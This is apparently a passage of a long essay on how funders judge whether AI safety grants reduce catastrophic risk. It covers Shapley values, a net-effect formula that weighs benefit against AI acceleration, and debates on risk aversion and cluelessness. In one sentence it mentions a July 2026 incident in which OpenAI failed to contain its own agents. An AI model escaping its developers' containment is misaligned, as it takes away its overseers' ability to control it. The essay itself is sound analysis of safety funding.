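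The value of a grant also depends on when it is made. If another funder has finished investigating the project and is ready to pay, it has already used the staff time, so paying in its place frees only money, which may sit unspent. If the other funder hasn't started investigating, paying early also frees several weeks of a grantmaker's time, which can go into approving a different project. That could bring the value of the grant back up to 72 units. A funder should therefore ask other funders how far their investigations have got, as well as whether they expect to pay.

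Some funders run out of money before they run out of good applications. Zvi struggled to find worthy applicants when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, but by 2025 many good applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support. If a grant frees $1 million there, another applicant will probably receive it in the same round. At Coefficient Giving, the same money may go unspent until a grantmaker has time to use it.

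### Why several funders can claim the same success

When a project needs several people or organisations, each of them can have a counterfactual impact equal to the whole result. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of Victoria, who learns about effective altruism from one organisation and then gives $1 million to charities that another organisation recommends. If Victoria or either organisation had been missing, the charities wouldn't have received the money. Each of the three therefore has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, but their combined impact is also $1 million, not $3 million.

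The claims can't be added together because each compares the real world with a different alternative. Victoria's claim compares it with a world in which she does nothing but both organisations still exist. What the three achieved together is the difference between the real world and one without any of them. A philanthropist who adds up the successes in several funders' annual reports can likewise count one success several times.

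Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that funders should avoid this double counting by using the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The Shapley value of a person or organisation is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. In his example, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10 units.

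If they choose the joint project, neither of them achieves anything alone, so whoever joins second adds all 15 units.

| Order of joining | Alice adds | Bob adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, then Bob | 0 | 15 |
| Bob, then Alice | 15 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Written as a formula, where *v* is the benefit that a given group can produce without anyone else, Alice's Shapley value is

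½ × [*v*(Alice) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ × [*v*(Alice and Bob) − *v*(Bob)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 15 = 7.5.

If three parties are all needed, each gets a third. With separate projects, Alice and Bob each have a Shapley value of 10.

Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 units in the joint project and 10 in a separate one. If both choose the option with the higher counterfactual impact, they fund the joint project and produce 15 units in total. If both choose the one with the higher Shapley value, they fund the separate projects and produce 20. Sempere concludes that donors who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good.

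Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total achieved. If Newton had not invented calculus, Leibniz would have, and vice versa, so each man's counterfactual impact was zero, while each man's Shapley value is half the total. Displacement has a similar effect. Suppose two funders would both pay for a project worth 100 units, and whichever doesn't have to will pay for something worth 60. Together they produce 160 units. If either were absent, the other would still pay for the better project, so each funder's counterfactual impact is only 60, and the two add up to 120. Each one's Shapley value is (100 + 60) / 2 = 80, and these add up to the full 160.

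Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. He imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and release it to the public. If the first release does all the damage, each of the ten can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. Each person's counterfactual impact is then zero, but each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the damage. An AI company that releases a dangerous system because a competitor was about to do the same could make the same excuse.

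### Which measure to use for a decision

The discussion below *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* contains a strong argument against dividing a project's benefit among its contributors when deciding what to do. Suppose that a project worth $1 billion will fail unless one more person spends $2 on it. If that person counts only a billionth of the success as their own, spending $2 seems to produce only $1 of benefit, so they keep their money and the world loses $1 billion.

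Alice could make the same mistake. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back, she should complete it and produce 15 units rather than pay for a separate project that produces 10. But if she uses the Shapley values calculated before Bob paid, she will compare 7.5 with 10 and choose the separate project.

This is a mistake in applying Shapley values more than a fault in the measure. Once Bob has paid, only Alice still has to decide, and with a single party the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. Sempere points out, however, that treating other people's money as settled gives Alice a reason to wait. She can let Bob pay first, then claim all 15 units. Funders deal with one another every year, so if Alice always waits, Bob will probably learn to wait too, and good projects will lose months while each hopes the other will pay.

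Alice and Bob can also avoid the problem by talking before either pays. By persuading Bob to fund a different project from hers, Alice raises the total from 15 units to 20, and a careful counterfactual estimate would include those 5 extra units. Large AI safety funders are few enough to have such conversations about most big grants. Shapley values are more useful when there are too many donors for that, or when donors don't trust one another.

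Shapley values also depend on how one counts the parties. In another of Sempere's invented examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 500,000 people get vaccinated. Counting the government as one party gives the charity a Shapley value of 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. Counting it as ten agencies that are all needed reduces the charity's value to about 45,000, at $2.20 each.

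When deciding on a single grant, a funder should compare what would happen with and without it, including how other funders would react. Shapley values are better for dividing credit afterwards, for instance when a philanthropist compares the records of two funders that both paid for a successful laboratory. They can also help two funders agree on how to share a cost.

### Why not to think only on the margin

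A funder that always asks what would happen without its money can change how applicants behave. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million and two possible programmes, each costing $1 million, that are worth 80 and 20 units. If the laboratory pays for the better programme itself, a grant for the other is worth 20 units. If it pays for the weaker programme and asks a funder to save the better one, the grant appears to be worth 80.

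This is why Zvi advises donors not to think only on the margin, that is, only about what one more dollar would do. He argues that thinking this way rewards organisations for putting their most valuable work in danger and punishes those that protect it. He says donors who give only when a key project or the whole organisation would otherwise be in trouble are "defecting", because they leave others to pay for everything else. He raises money for his own non-profit and his blog in the same post, so he would benefit if donors took this advice, but the example of the laboratory doesn't depend on his motives.

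A funder can guard against this and still ask what would have happened without the grant. A sensible laboratory that was $1 million short would cut its weaker programme, so the funder can value the grant at 20 units whichever programme the laboratory asks it to support. The funder can also offer to pay a fixed share of an organisation's budget each year. The organisation then gains nothing by appearing to be in danger, and other funders know how much is left for them to pay.

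Zvi also wants donors to give some money as a reward for past work. Such a grant can't change that work, so its counterfactual impact depends on what the recipient does next and on what people do in the hope of similar rewards. He makes this case for supporting Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and gave up what looked like most of his wealth when he left OpenAI so that he could speak freely about it. Rewarding him might encourage employees at other AI companies to speak out, but only if they hear about the reward and expect to receive one too. A single donor who does this once will probably have little effect on them, but a group of funders that did it regularly could have much more.

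## Putting numbers on the net effect

Once a funder has traced a grant's effects and asked which of them would have happened anyway, it can combine the answers in one formula:

net effect = *a* × *B* − *b* × (*d* × *r* + *O*)

*B* is how much the project lowers catastrophic risk. *d* is how many days closer it brings powerful AI, *r* is the risk that each lost day adds, and *O* is all the other harm the project does, such as false reassurance or political backlash. *a* and *b* are the shares of the benefit and the harm, respectively, that are additional.

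### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a research group asks for $5 million to develop a training method that makes language models admit when they are unsure. The funder guesses that the method would lower catastrophic risk by 10 units. Because AI companies would also find the method useful, the funder guesses it would bring powerful AI 0.2 days closer. Other harms come to 1 unit.

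The funder also needs a value for lost time. Suppose that losing a year of preparation adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. One percentage point is 10,000 risk units, so each lost day adds about 27.4 units (10,000 / 365), and each lost hour adds about 1.1.

If none of these effects would have occurred without the grant, both additional shares are 100%, and the net effect is

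10 − (0.2 × 27.4 + 1) = 10 − 6.5 = +3.5 units.

So the grant lowers risk. If the acceleration is 0.4 days instead, the harm rises to about 12 units and the net effect is about −2. The sign changes when the harm from lost time reaches 9 units, at 9 / 27.4 = 0.33 days of acceleration, or about eight hours.

Now suppose that another funder would probably have paid for the same research, but would have required the group to keep the training method confidential. Much of the benefit would then have come about anyway, but little of the harm. If 40% of the benefit and 80% of the harm are additional, the original case becomes

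0.4 × 10 − 0.8 × 6.5 = 4 − 5.2 = −1.2 units.

The project still does more good than harm, but this funder's grant is harmful on net. A full estimate would include the effect of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. If that lowers risk by 2 units, the grant's total effect is +0.8.

It is easy to discount the harm twice. The 0.2 days might come from a method that speeds up progress by 0.1% and that companies would have found themselves 200 days later (0.001 × 200 = 0.2). That figure already accounts for the companies' own research, so *b* should cover only whether the project would have gone ahead without this funder, and on what terms.

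### Which input to investigate

The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held at their original values, before the grant stopped lowering risk.

| Input | Original value | Value at which the net effect is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 units | 6.5 units |
| Additional share of the benefit | 100% | 65% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.33 days |
| Risk added by a lost year | 1 percentage point | 1.6 percentage points |
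| Other harms | 1 unit | 4.5 units |

The estimate is about as sensitive to the benefit as to the acceleration, but the funder should investigate the acceleration first because it can learn more about that. If the 0.2 days assumes that companies would otherwise have found the method 200 days later, the net effect changes sign when that delay reaches about 330 days. An engineer who has worked at an AI company may know roughly whether seven months or a year is closer to the truth, but nobody can offer similar help with whether the project will lower the probability of catastrophe by ten millionths or by six.

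The acceleration is also the input most likely to be wrong by a large factor. In the dispute over human feedback, Christiano and Habryka were looking back at the release of ChatGPT, and their estimates still ranged from one week to sixteen weeks.

The funder should use the probability-weighted average acceleration, not the most likely one. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the method brings powerful AI closer by 0.05 days and a 1% chance that it is a breakthrough that brings it closer by 20 days. The most likely figure gives a net effect of +7.6 units, while the average, 0.25 days, gives only +2.2. The 1% chance of a breakthrough therefore removes most of the grant's value.

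The risk added by a lost day matters just as much to the result, but it hardly changes between proposals. A funder can estimate it once and use the same figure for every grant.

### How much risk a lost day adds

The figure of one percentage point a year measures how fast the risk would fall if the world had more time. It depends only partly on how large the risk is. A lost year adds one percentage point if the probability of catastrophe is 10% and another year of preparation would remove a tenth of it, or if the probability is 50% and another year would remove a fiftieth.

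*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by an anonymous grantmaker, argues that an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if alignment theory were anything like it is today. The strategy is therefore to fund only work that might delay or prevent such a system, especially work that makes an aligned one more likely to come first. On this view, delay lowers the probability of catastrophe only if people use the time to improve the theory, though a year's delay still gives everyone another year of life if they don't.

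The main argument that delay lowers risk is that people use the time. Safety researchers get more results, governments try out laws and correct them, and companies find faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents in July 2026 suggests that much of this work remains to be done.

One of the three main arguments on the other side is that chips accumulate while developers hold back, so later progress may be more abrupt. This is a stronger argument against a pause in AI development than for a grant that speeds up an algorithm. Factories make chips in either case, and the grant only means that powerful systems arrive after a few hours' less chip production.

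Less careful developers may also catch up. A single figure for acceleration can mislead because it doesn't show who gets faster. If every company can copy a published method, the gaps between them stay the same and everyone loses the same few hours. If only the most careful company can use it, that company's lead grows, and it can spend the extra hours on testing without bringing powerful AI any closer. If only a careless rival can use it, risk may rise even though the leading company's schedule hasn't changed. A funder who expects a result to stay inside one company should therefore use a different value of *r* for that grant.

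Finally, other dangers continue during a delay. A nuclear war or pandemic could happen in that time, and safe transformative AI might help prevent it. If such dangers carry 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk a year and transformative AI would remove half of that, a year's delay adds 0.05 points, which is small compared with the one point assumed above.

Some of these dangers come from AI systems that already exist. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, estimated that an AI matching top virologists on certain tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within months. Staying at this stage longer means more years of exposure unless defences improve too. But most epidemics would be far too small to count as catastrophes here,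 so only a small part of the increase belongs in the calculation.

In 2020 Muehlhauser described how faster AI might either raise or lower catastrophic risk, but he gave no figure for either effect. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's account that even the governance work he had found most helpful had presumably improved the odds only very slightly, and that there was usually some doubt about whether the effect was good or bad.

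The next table gives the net effect of the $5 million grant for several values of a lost year. The negative value is for someone who thinks delay does slightly more harm than good.

| Risk added by a lost year (percentage points) | Net effect if everything is additional | Net effect if 40% of the benefit and 80% of the harm are additional |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +10.1 | +4.1 |
| 0 | +9.0 | +3.2 |
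| 0.5 | +6.3 | +1.0 |
| 1 | +3.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| 3 | −7.4 | −10.0 |

A lost day seems more likely than not to add risk, because the amount of safety work done each day has grown so much and the opposing arguments apply mostly to special cases. The size of the effect is a guess, and two careful people could easily choose 0.5 and 2 and then disagree about whether the grant does good.

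### How funders estimate in practice

Funders make detailed calculations of this kind in other fields. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives the example of a trial of statins, a type of cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. Staff estimated that a successful treatment would produce $54 billion of benefit a year and that the grant would bring it forward by one year. They put the chance of success at 40% and the full cost of the research, including later trials, at $7 million. The estimated return was therefore 0.4 × $54 billion / $7 million, or about 3,000 times the cost.

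More than a year later, the staff thought they should have put the chance of success closer to 30%, that widespread use might take 18 years instead of 8, and that the grant had brought the treatment forward by about three years instead of one. The last correction outweighed the other two. So even in a field with clinical trials and good data on deaths, the estimate of what would have happened without the grant was wrong by a factor of three.

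Another example is a cheap method for detecting lead in paint, where the estimated return was about 6,500 times the cost. The staff gave a range for many of the inputs and checked that the grant still cleared their bar of 2,000 when they replaced any one best guess with its pessimistic value. But several guesses can be wrong together. If half as many countries adopt the method and it deserves half as much of the credit, both within the staff's ranges, the return falls to about 1,600. That is below the bar, but the grant would still do good, since the calculation has no term for harm. An AI safety grant can increase risk, so if two guesses are too optimistic, a grant that was expected to do good can do harm.

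AI safety grantmakers calculate much less. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use rough calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will pass Congress, which are easier partly because the answers eventually become known.

Open Philanthropy once tried to set a bar for its grants on AI, biosecurity and related causes, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed another large funder. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, describes the exercise in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023). Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one, then divided the list into tiers. They also worked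 out how much they could spend each year if the available money had to last at least about 20 years. They decided to fund anything at least as good as the fourth tier, and some grants in the fifth. About 40% of the past spending would have met the fourth-tier standard, and about 70% the fifth-tier standard.

Karnofsky wrote that the ideal method would be to estimate each grant's value per dollar, perhaps measured by how much it reduced the probability of existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had given him recommendations he believed or understood well enough to follow against his informal judgment. He didn't consider the approach hopeless, but he thought doing it well would take much more time than anyone had spent, and he preferred to use that time finding and investigating grants.

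Other funders also turn judgments into numbers without estimating risk directly. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi 2026) describes a funding platform run by Habryka whose first round was due to give out about $20 million. Each participant draws a curve for each applicant showing how much they value each additional dollar it receives. Participants then take turns giving to the applicant their own curves rank highest. Coefficient Giving told outside donors in 2025 that it could usually find them AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones Good Ventures was funding.

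Comparisons like these help a funder choose among good projects, but they don't show whether a grant is better than making no grant. A ranking looks the same whether the grants at the bottom raise risk slightly or lower it slightly. "Five times as cost-effective" means nothing if the grant used for comparison does net harm. Funders could easily fix part of this by asking staff to rank "make no grant" alongside the other options.

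### Coefficient Giving's bar

Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing teams do have a numerical bar. The funder's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The funder assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to anyone, so $1 given to someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100 units. It values an extra year of healthy life at 100,000 units.

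Until July 2026, Coefficient Giving's funding bar was about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar, often written 2,000x. It is now about 1,000x, or a year of healthy life for every $100, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Coefficient Giving lowered the bar because it expected much more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the coming years, not because the grants had become less effective.

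Such a bar works well when someone can estimate the value of success. A Coefficient Giving staff member, quoted in Zvi (2026), applies it to the Jones Act, a century-old American law that restricts shipping between domestic ports. At 1,000x, the funder could spend $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early. That implies early repeal is worth 1.7 million × 1,000 / 0.01 = 170 billion units, or 17 billion per year. Economists can debate the 17 billion using data on ships and prices. A funder can similarly guess the chance of passing a law on AI incidents, but no data exist on how many catastrophes the law would prevent.

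Coefficient Giving doesn't apply the bar to AI safety. 80,000 Hours argues that the funder can't think its AI safety grants do much less good per dollar, because its mission is to help others as much as it can. This is a reasonable guess about what Coefficient Giving believes, but it isn't evidence of what the grants achieve.

In a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive, one risk unit would be 8,000 expected deaths. If each person lost 30 years of healthy life, that would be 240,000 years. At the bar of $100 per year, a funder could pay roughly $24 million to remove one risk unit, compared with $12 million at the old bar. Both figures ignore future generations, whose interests are the main reason many of these funders work on catastrophic risk.

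In the original case, the $5 million grant in the worked example lowers risk by 3.5 units at about $1.4 million per unit, so it would clear either bar easily. If only 40% of the benefit but 80% of the harm is additional, the grant fails at any price. Doubling or halving the bar would not change either result.

### Published prices for reducing risk

A few people have tried to put a price directly on reducing existential risk. *.01% Fund*, a proposal for a new funding agency, suggests paying $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point cut from the risk. That is 100 risk units, so the price is $1 million to $10 million a unit. Its author later called the figures off-the-cuff and "very not robust", though other people had independently reached similar ones.

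The price also applies only if the project succeeds. A project that meets it but has a one-in-five chance of success would cost five times as much per unit on average. The cost is supposed to include the value of the staff's time as well as the money spent, so a team that works for low salaries costs more than its budget suggests.

In the worked example, the grant costs $500,000 per unit if the funder ignores the harm and $1.4 million per unit if the funder counts it. A funder at the bottom of the range would approve the grant only if it ignored the harm, while a funder at the top would approve it either way.

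The higher price also leaves less room for error. A $5 million grant that just meets a price of $1 million a unit lowers risk by 5 units, so it would do harm only if the funder had underestimated the acceleration by more than about four hours. At $10 million a unit, the grant has to lower risk by only half a unit, and an underestimate of 26 minutes would cancel that benefit. As more money enters AI safety and funders accept weaker proposals, they will probably approve more grants whose benefits barely exceed their harms.

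Published prices for reducing risk are hard to compare because people mean different things by the same words. *What does good look like for longtermism?* collects figures from several commenters. Most seemed to be thinking of 0.01 percentage points of risk over the century, but Sempere gave a range for 0.01 points each year. If that yearly reduction lasted for a century, it would add up to nearly a full percentage point, about a hundred times as much. Charities' estimates of their own cost-effectiveness are also probably biased, according to the same article.

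Better evidence will be hard to get, because nobody can run a randomised trial to see whether a grant prevents human extinction. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* considers measuring intermediate outcomes, such as whether lobbying gets laws passed, but finds that there are too few projects of most kinds for this to work. Fellowships are an exception, because a funder can combine several cohorts and compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as MATS could. That comparison would measure the effect on careers, but the funder would still have to guess how much risk each career removes.

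### The charge of false precision

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows enough to justify a result of "+3.5 units". If the funder is confident only that the acceleration is between half an hour and two days, the net effect could be anywhere from +8.4 to −46. A board member who sees "+3.5" beside a budget may mistake it for a measurement and stop asking questions.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges similar problems in its global health work, warning that models can overweight whatever is easy to measure and that people can miss important harms even with good data. In the formula, a harm nobody has thought of counts as zero. The estimate of 1 unit for other harms is especially weak because a funder could use the same figure for almost any proposal.

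A funder who refuses to estimate still makes the same assumptions but doesn't write them down. Anyone who accepts the other inputs and approves the $5 million grant because they think it lowers risk is assuming that it brings powerful AI closer by less than eight hours. If they don't state that assumption, a colleague who knows how quickly companies adopt new training methods can't correct it. Coefficient Giving argues that its own calculations force it to confront hard questions and make its reasoning clearer and more consistent.

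Writing estimates down also lets a funder catch contradictions. A funder might reject an interpretability project because losing a day is terrible, then approve a set of automatically scored tasks because a day hardly matters. Both decisions can sound sensible in a meeting, but if the first implies that a lost day adds 27 units and the second implies 3, the funder should reconsider at least one of them.

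Karnofsky's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the time a calculation takes. If a calculation takes a week and the funder trusts its own judgment more than the result, it would do better to spend the week investigating another grant. But Karnofsky was trying to compare the value of every grant, which requires a figure for each one. To find out whether a single grant does harm, a funder only needs to know whether the harm exceeds the benefit, and a few minutes are often enough. For example, ten minutes of acceleration adds about 0.2 units of risk, so if a project has a benefit of around 10 units and no other serious harm, the funder can stop calculating.

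The critics are right about single figures, especially when they are used to rank AI safety grants by cost per unit. Their objection is much weaker against break-even values. The statement "This grant does harm if it brings powerful AI closer by more than eight hours" makes no claim about the actual acceleration, and it is definite enough for an engineer to agree or disagree with. It still depends on guesses about the grant's benefit and the risk added by each lost day, so the funder should write those beside it. If a lost year adds 2 percentage points of risk instead of 1, the limit falls from eight hours to four, which is less than the funder's own estimate of the acceleration.

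## Deciding when the sign stays uncertain

A funder can finish all these calculations and still not know whether a grant brings powerful AI closer by more than eight hours. Experienced grantmakers often end up in this position. One would-be donor was holding back $300,000 to $400,000 for fear that AI safety was really a way of paying for more powerful AI. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, replied but declined to promise that a donation would do good. The manager thought that no action meant to improve the long-term future could have a high probability of being net positive, where "high" meant above about 60% or 70%.

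The manager told readers not to trust the exact figures, but had a general reason for them. Each project works only if a long series of assumptions holds, and one wrong assumption can make a project harmful instead of beneficial.

A funder who is unsure about each grant can still be confident that a large number of them will lower risk overall. Suppose each of 100 grants has a 65% chance of lowering risk by 1 unit and a 35% chance of raising it by 1. The expected total is a reduction of 30 units. If the results are independent, the chance that the grants raise risk overall is less than 1 in 1,000. But grants in the same field share assumptions. If all 100 depend on one belief, such as the belief that safety teams at AI companies make systems safer, there is a 35% chance that they all do harm. The manager thought the real correlation was high, though well short of complete, and that one or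 a few grants could easily outweigh the rest.

Now take a single grant with a 60% chance of lowering risk by 100 units and a 40% chance of raising it by 120. Its expected net effect is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = +12 units.

Funders and philosophers disagree about whether to make such a grant.

### Going by expected value

One answer is to make the grant unless the money could do more good elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* takes this approach. It treats a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It relies mainly on historical evidence, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the agricultural research that started the Green Revolution, which by the usual estimate saved about a billion people from starvation. Coefficient Giving also expects the best opportunities to look risky, because other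 funders have probably already backed the ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal.

A success like the Green Revolution would outweigh many projects that achieve nothing, but Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, warn that some failures may do harm on the same scale. They accept that benefits may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. They argue that the same reasons suggest harms are heavy-tailed too, with the worst projects doing orders of magnitude more damage than ordinary bad ones.

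Suppose a funder makes 100 grants. One lowers risk by 1,000 units, nine lower it by 10 units each and ninety do nothing, for a total reduction of 1,090 units. If one of the ninety instead raises risk by 1,000 units, the total reduction falls to 90. If it raises risk by 1,500, the funder has done more harm than good, even though 99 of the 100 grants were harmless or helpful.

Kokotajlo and Oprea give several arguments for the second tail. One is crowding out: if a project discourages somebody more competent from attempting the same goal, the loss can be as large as the success would have been. Another is that a project's effect depends on the product of many factors, which tends to produce a few enormous values. This seems weaker as an argument about harm, because multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one. It suggests that harms can be very large but doesn't show how often they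 happen.

The two tails also needn't be equally heavy. People design safety projects to reduce risk, and deliberate work usually achieves more than a side effect does. Another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that research aimed at a goal does about ten times as much for it as research that contributes by accident. The first manager's examples of the worst harm were mostly unrelated to technical safety grants. One was the founding of DeepMind by people worried about AI safety, after another worried person introduced them to their first investor. On that evidence, a funder should look for the heavy tail of harm mainly among grants that help start or strengthen organisations.

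Funders can't rule out rare disasters by looking at their own records. After 100 grants without one, a funder can be 95% confident only that disasters follow fewer than about 3% of grants. At 3%, with a loss of 1,000 units each time, the average loss from disasters would be 30 units per grant, far more than the 10.9 units each grant gained in the example.

Coefficient Giving partly allows for this. Its grantmakers consider how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided, and look for projects where "the worst case is acceptable". It doesn't say how bad an acceptable worst case can be. It also suspects its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants.

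That optimism matters much more when a grant can do harm. If the 60/40 grant's chance of success is really 54%, its expected effect falls from +12 units to −1.2. If failure were harmless, the same error would only reduce the expected benefit from 60 units to 54. Maximising expected value is a sound rule, but a funder has to know the odds to within a few percentage points to apply it when a grant could do harm, and few funders can claim to know them that precisely.

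### Giving harm extra weight

A more cautious funder might count possible harm double. The 60/40 grant would then score 60 − 96 = −36 units, and the funder would reject it. Whether this makes sense depends on whether the funder wants to avoid bad outcomes for the world, whoever causes them, or to avoid causing harm itself.

These motives can favour different grants. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that the figures below measure how well the world goes. A plan for shutting down AI systems in an emergency would help greatly if AI is hard to control, but otherwise it would give governments a power they might misuse. A training programme would help a little in either case.

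| Funder's choice | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Emergency shutdown plan | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Training programme | 10 | 110 | 60 |

Both grants add 10 on average. The shutdown plan raises the worst result from 0 to 30, so a funder who fears bad outcomes should choose it. But it also has a 50% chance of making things worse, so a funder who fears causing harm will choose the training programme.

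In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues call the fear of one's own grant failing or doing harm "difference-making risk aversion". They argue that it conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. The coin-toss example below is theirs, with a number filled in that they leave open.

| Choice | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
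|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | +10 | +10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 | 0 | +25 |

Options A and B each give a 50% chance of a world worth 10. Otherwise, A gives a world worth 20 and B gives one worth 25, so anybody who cares only about the world should prefer B. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B has a 50% chance of making a difference of 25 and a 50% chance of making none. If a donor values a difference by its square root, which is one way to represent risk aversion, A scores √10, or about 3.2, and B scores half of √25, or 2.5, so the donor chooses A even though it is worse for the world.

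Cautious donors can also do less good as a group than they would by taking risks. In another of the paper's examples, two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one of them will succeed. If the harm from each safe project equals half a life, two safe projects achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, while two risky ones save four. Both people may still choose the safe project because neither wants to be the one who saved nobody. Two AI safety funders could make the same mistake if each refused to support one of two rival research programmes when one of the two was bound to work.

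If a funder cares only about whether a catastrophe happens, fear of bad outcomes gives them no reason to count harm double. The 60/40 grant lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 12 units, so choosing a safe grant that certainly lowers it by 10 leaves the world in more danger, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Fear of bad outcomes affects the choice only when outcomes differ in severity, as in the shutdown plan example. A funder who still prefers the safe grant either doesn't want to cause harm or doesn't trust the 60% figure.

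Not wanting to cause harm may be a respectable reason. Most people think it is worse to injure somebody than to fail to prevent an injury, and Greaves and colleagues don't claim that benevolence is all that matters morally. *Better difference-making views* suggests ways to keep some of this caution without its odd results. For example, a donor could compare the options' outcomes in order from worst to best, instead of matching them by how the coin lands. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, option A gives 10 and 20, and option B gives 10 and 25. B now makes at least as large a difference as A at each rank, so even a cautious donor chooses it.

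A funder trying to reduce catastrophic risk has a better reason if it distrusts the 60% estimate. Lowering the estimate addresses that distrust better than doubling the harm, which penalises a well-understood risk as heavily as a wild guess.

### When nobody can set the odds

For some grants, a funder may have no good reason to put the chance of reducing risk at 60% rather than 40% or 70%. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and Hilary Greaves separated two forms of it in a 2016 paper. In simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect a good effect than a bad one, so the funder can ignore both. For example, moving a workshop from May to June changes who meets whom, which might lead to a discovery or a disaster decades later. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Export controls on chips, for example, might allow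 more time for safety work or make an agreement with China less likely.

A funder can represent complex cluelessness with a range of probabilities. If the earlier grant's chance of success could reasonably be anything from 40% to 70%, the grant's expected effect ranges from −32 to +34 units. Under the maximality rule, a funder may choose any option unless another option is better at every probability in the range. Making the grant is better at 70% and declining it is better at 40%, so the rule permits either.

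In 2021, Andreas Mogensen extended the argument to a choice most donors would find easy, between a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria and one that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. If each charity's effects on the far future outweigh its immediate ones and are this hard to assess, the maximality rule doesn't require a donor to choose the nets.

The rule still rejects some grants. Suppose the 60/40 grant pays for a campaign for a law, and adding a duty to report accidents would lower risk by another 5 units whether or not the rest of the law worked. The improved campaign's effect would range from −27 to +39 units. That range overlaps with the original one, but the improved campaign is 5 units better at any given probability, so the funder should never choose the original, even if they can't decide whether to support the law at all.

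Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). A range of probabilities covers outcomes that somebody has thought of, but many consequences of a grant haven't occurred to anyone, a problem DiGiovanni calls unawareness. He proposes a form of expected value that allows for the missing outcomes, but argues that almost nothing restricts how a person should model them. The result is so imprecise that nobody can say which of two strategies does more good overall. He also thinks people shouldn't rely on intuition, because altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparent benefit into a harm. He concludes that people who care equally about everybody affected, however distant, should suspend judgment.

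In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument and invited objections, and an essay competition produced several. *A case for ignoring unawareness* makes a practical objection. If the argument is right, there is no good reason to choose any action over another, so people lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that other reasons remain, such as rules against dishonesty and virtues like compassion. If calculations about the whole future can't guide anybody, those reasons should decide, and a person who ignores the argument may act against them.

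*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that cluelessness is a serious problem but objects to judging actions by their effect on total welfare. It recommends starting with the reasons for and against a particular action. Funders already do something like this when they list the ways a grant could help or harm. But such a list doesn't show how much weight each reason deserves, which was the original difficulty. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* explores how people might have reason to help strangers without knowing the effect on the whole future, much as they have reason to care for those they love. It acknowledges that it doesn't offer a complete theory.

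Whether a grant reduces catastrophic risk over the next few decades is a much narrower question than how it affects the total value of the future. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest when every consequence counts, however remote. The manager at the Long-Term Future Fund similarly said that cluelessness has less force if an avoidable AI catastrophe is likely within the next 10 to 100 years. Judging whether a grant reduces that danger is still hard, but it is easier than judging whether the grant improves the world in the year 4000.

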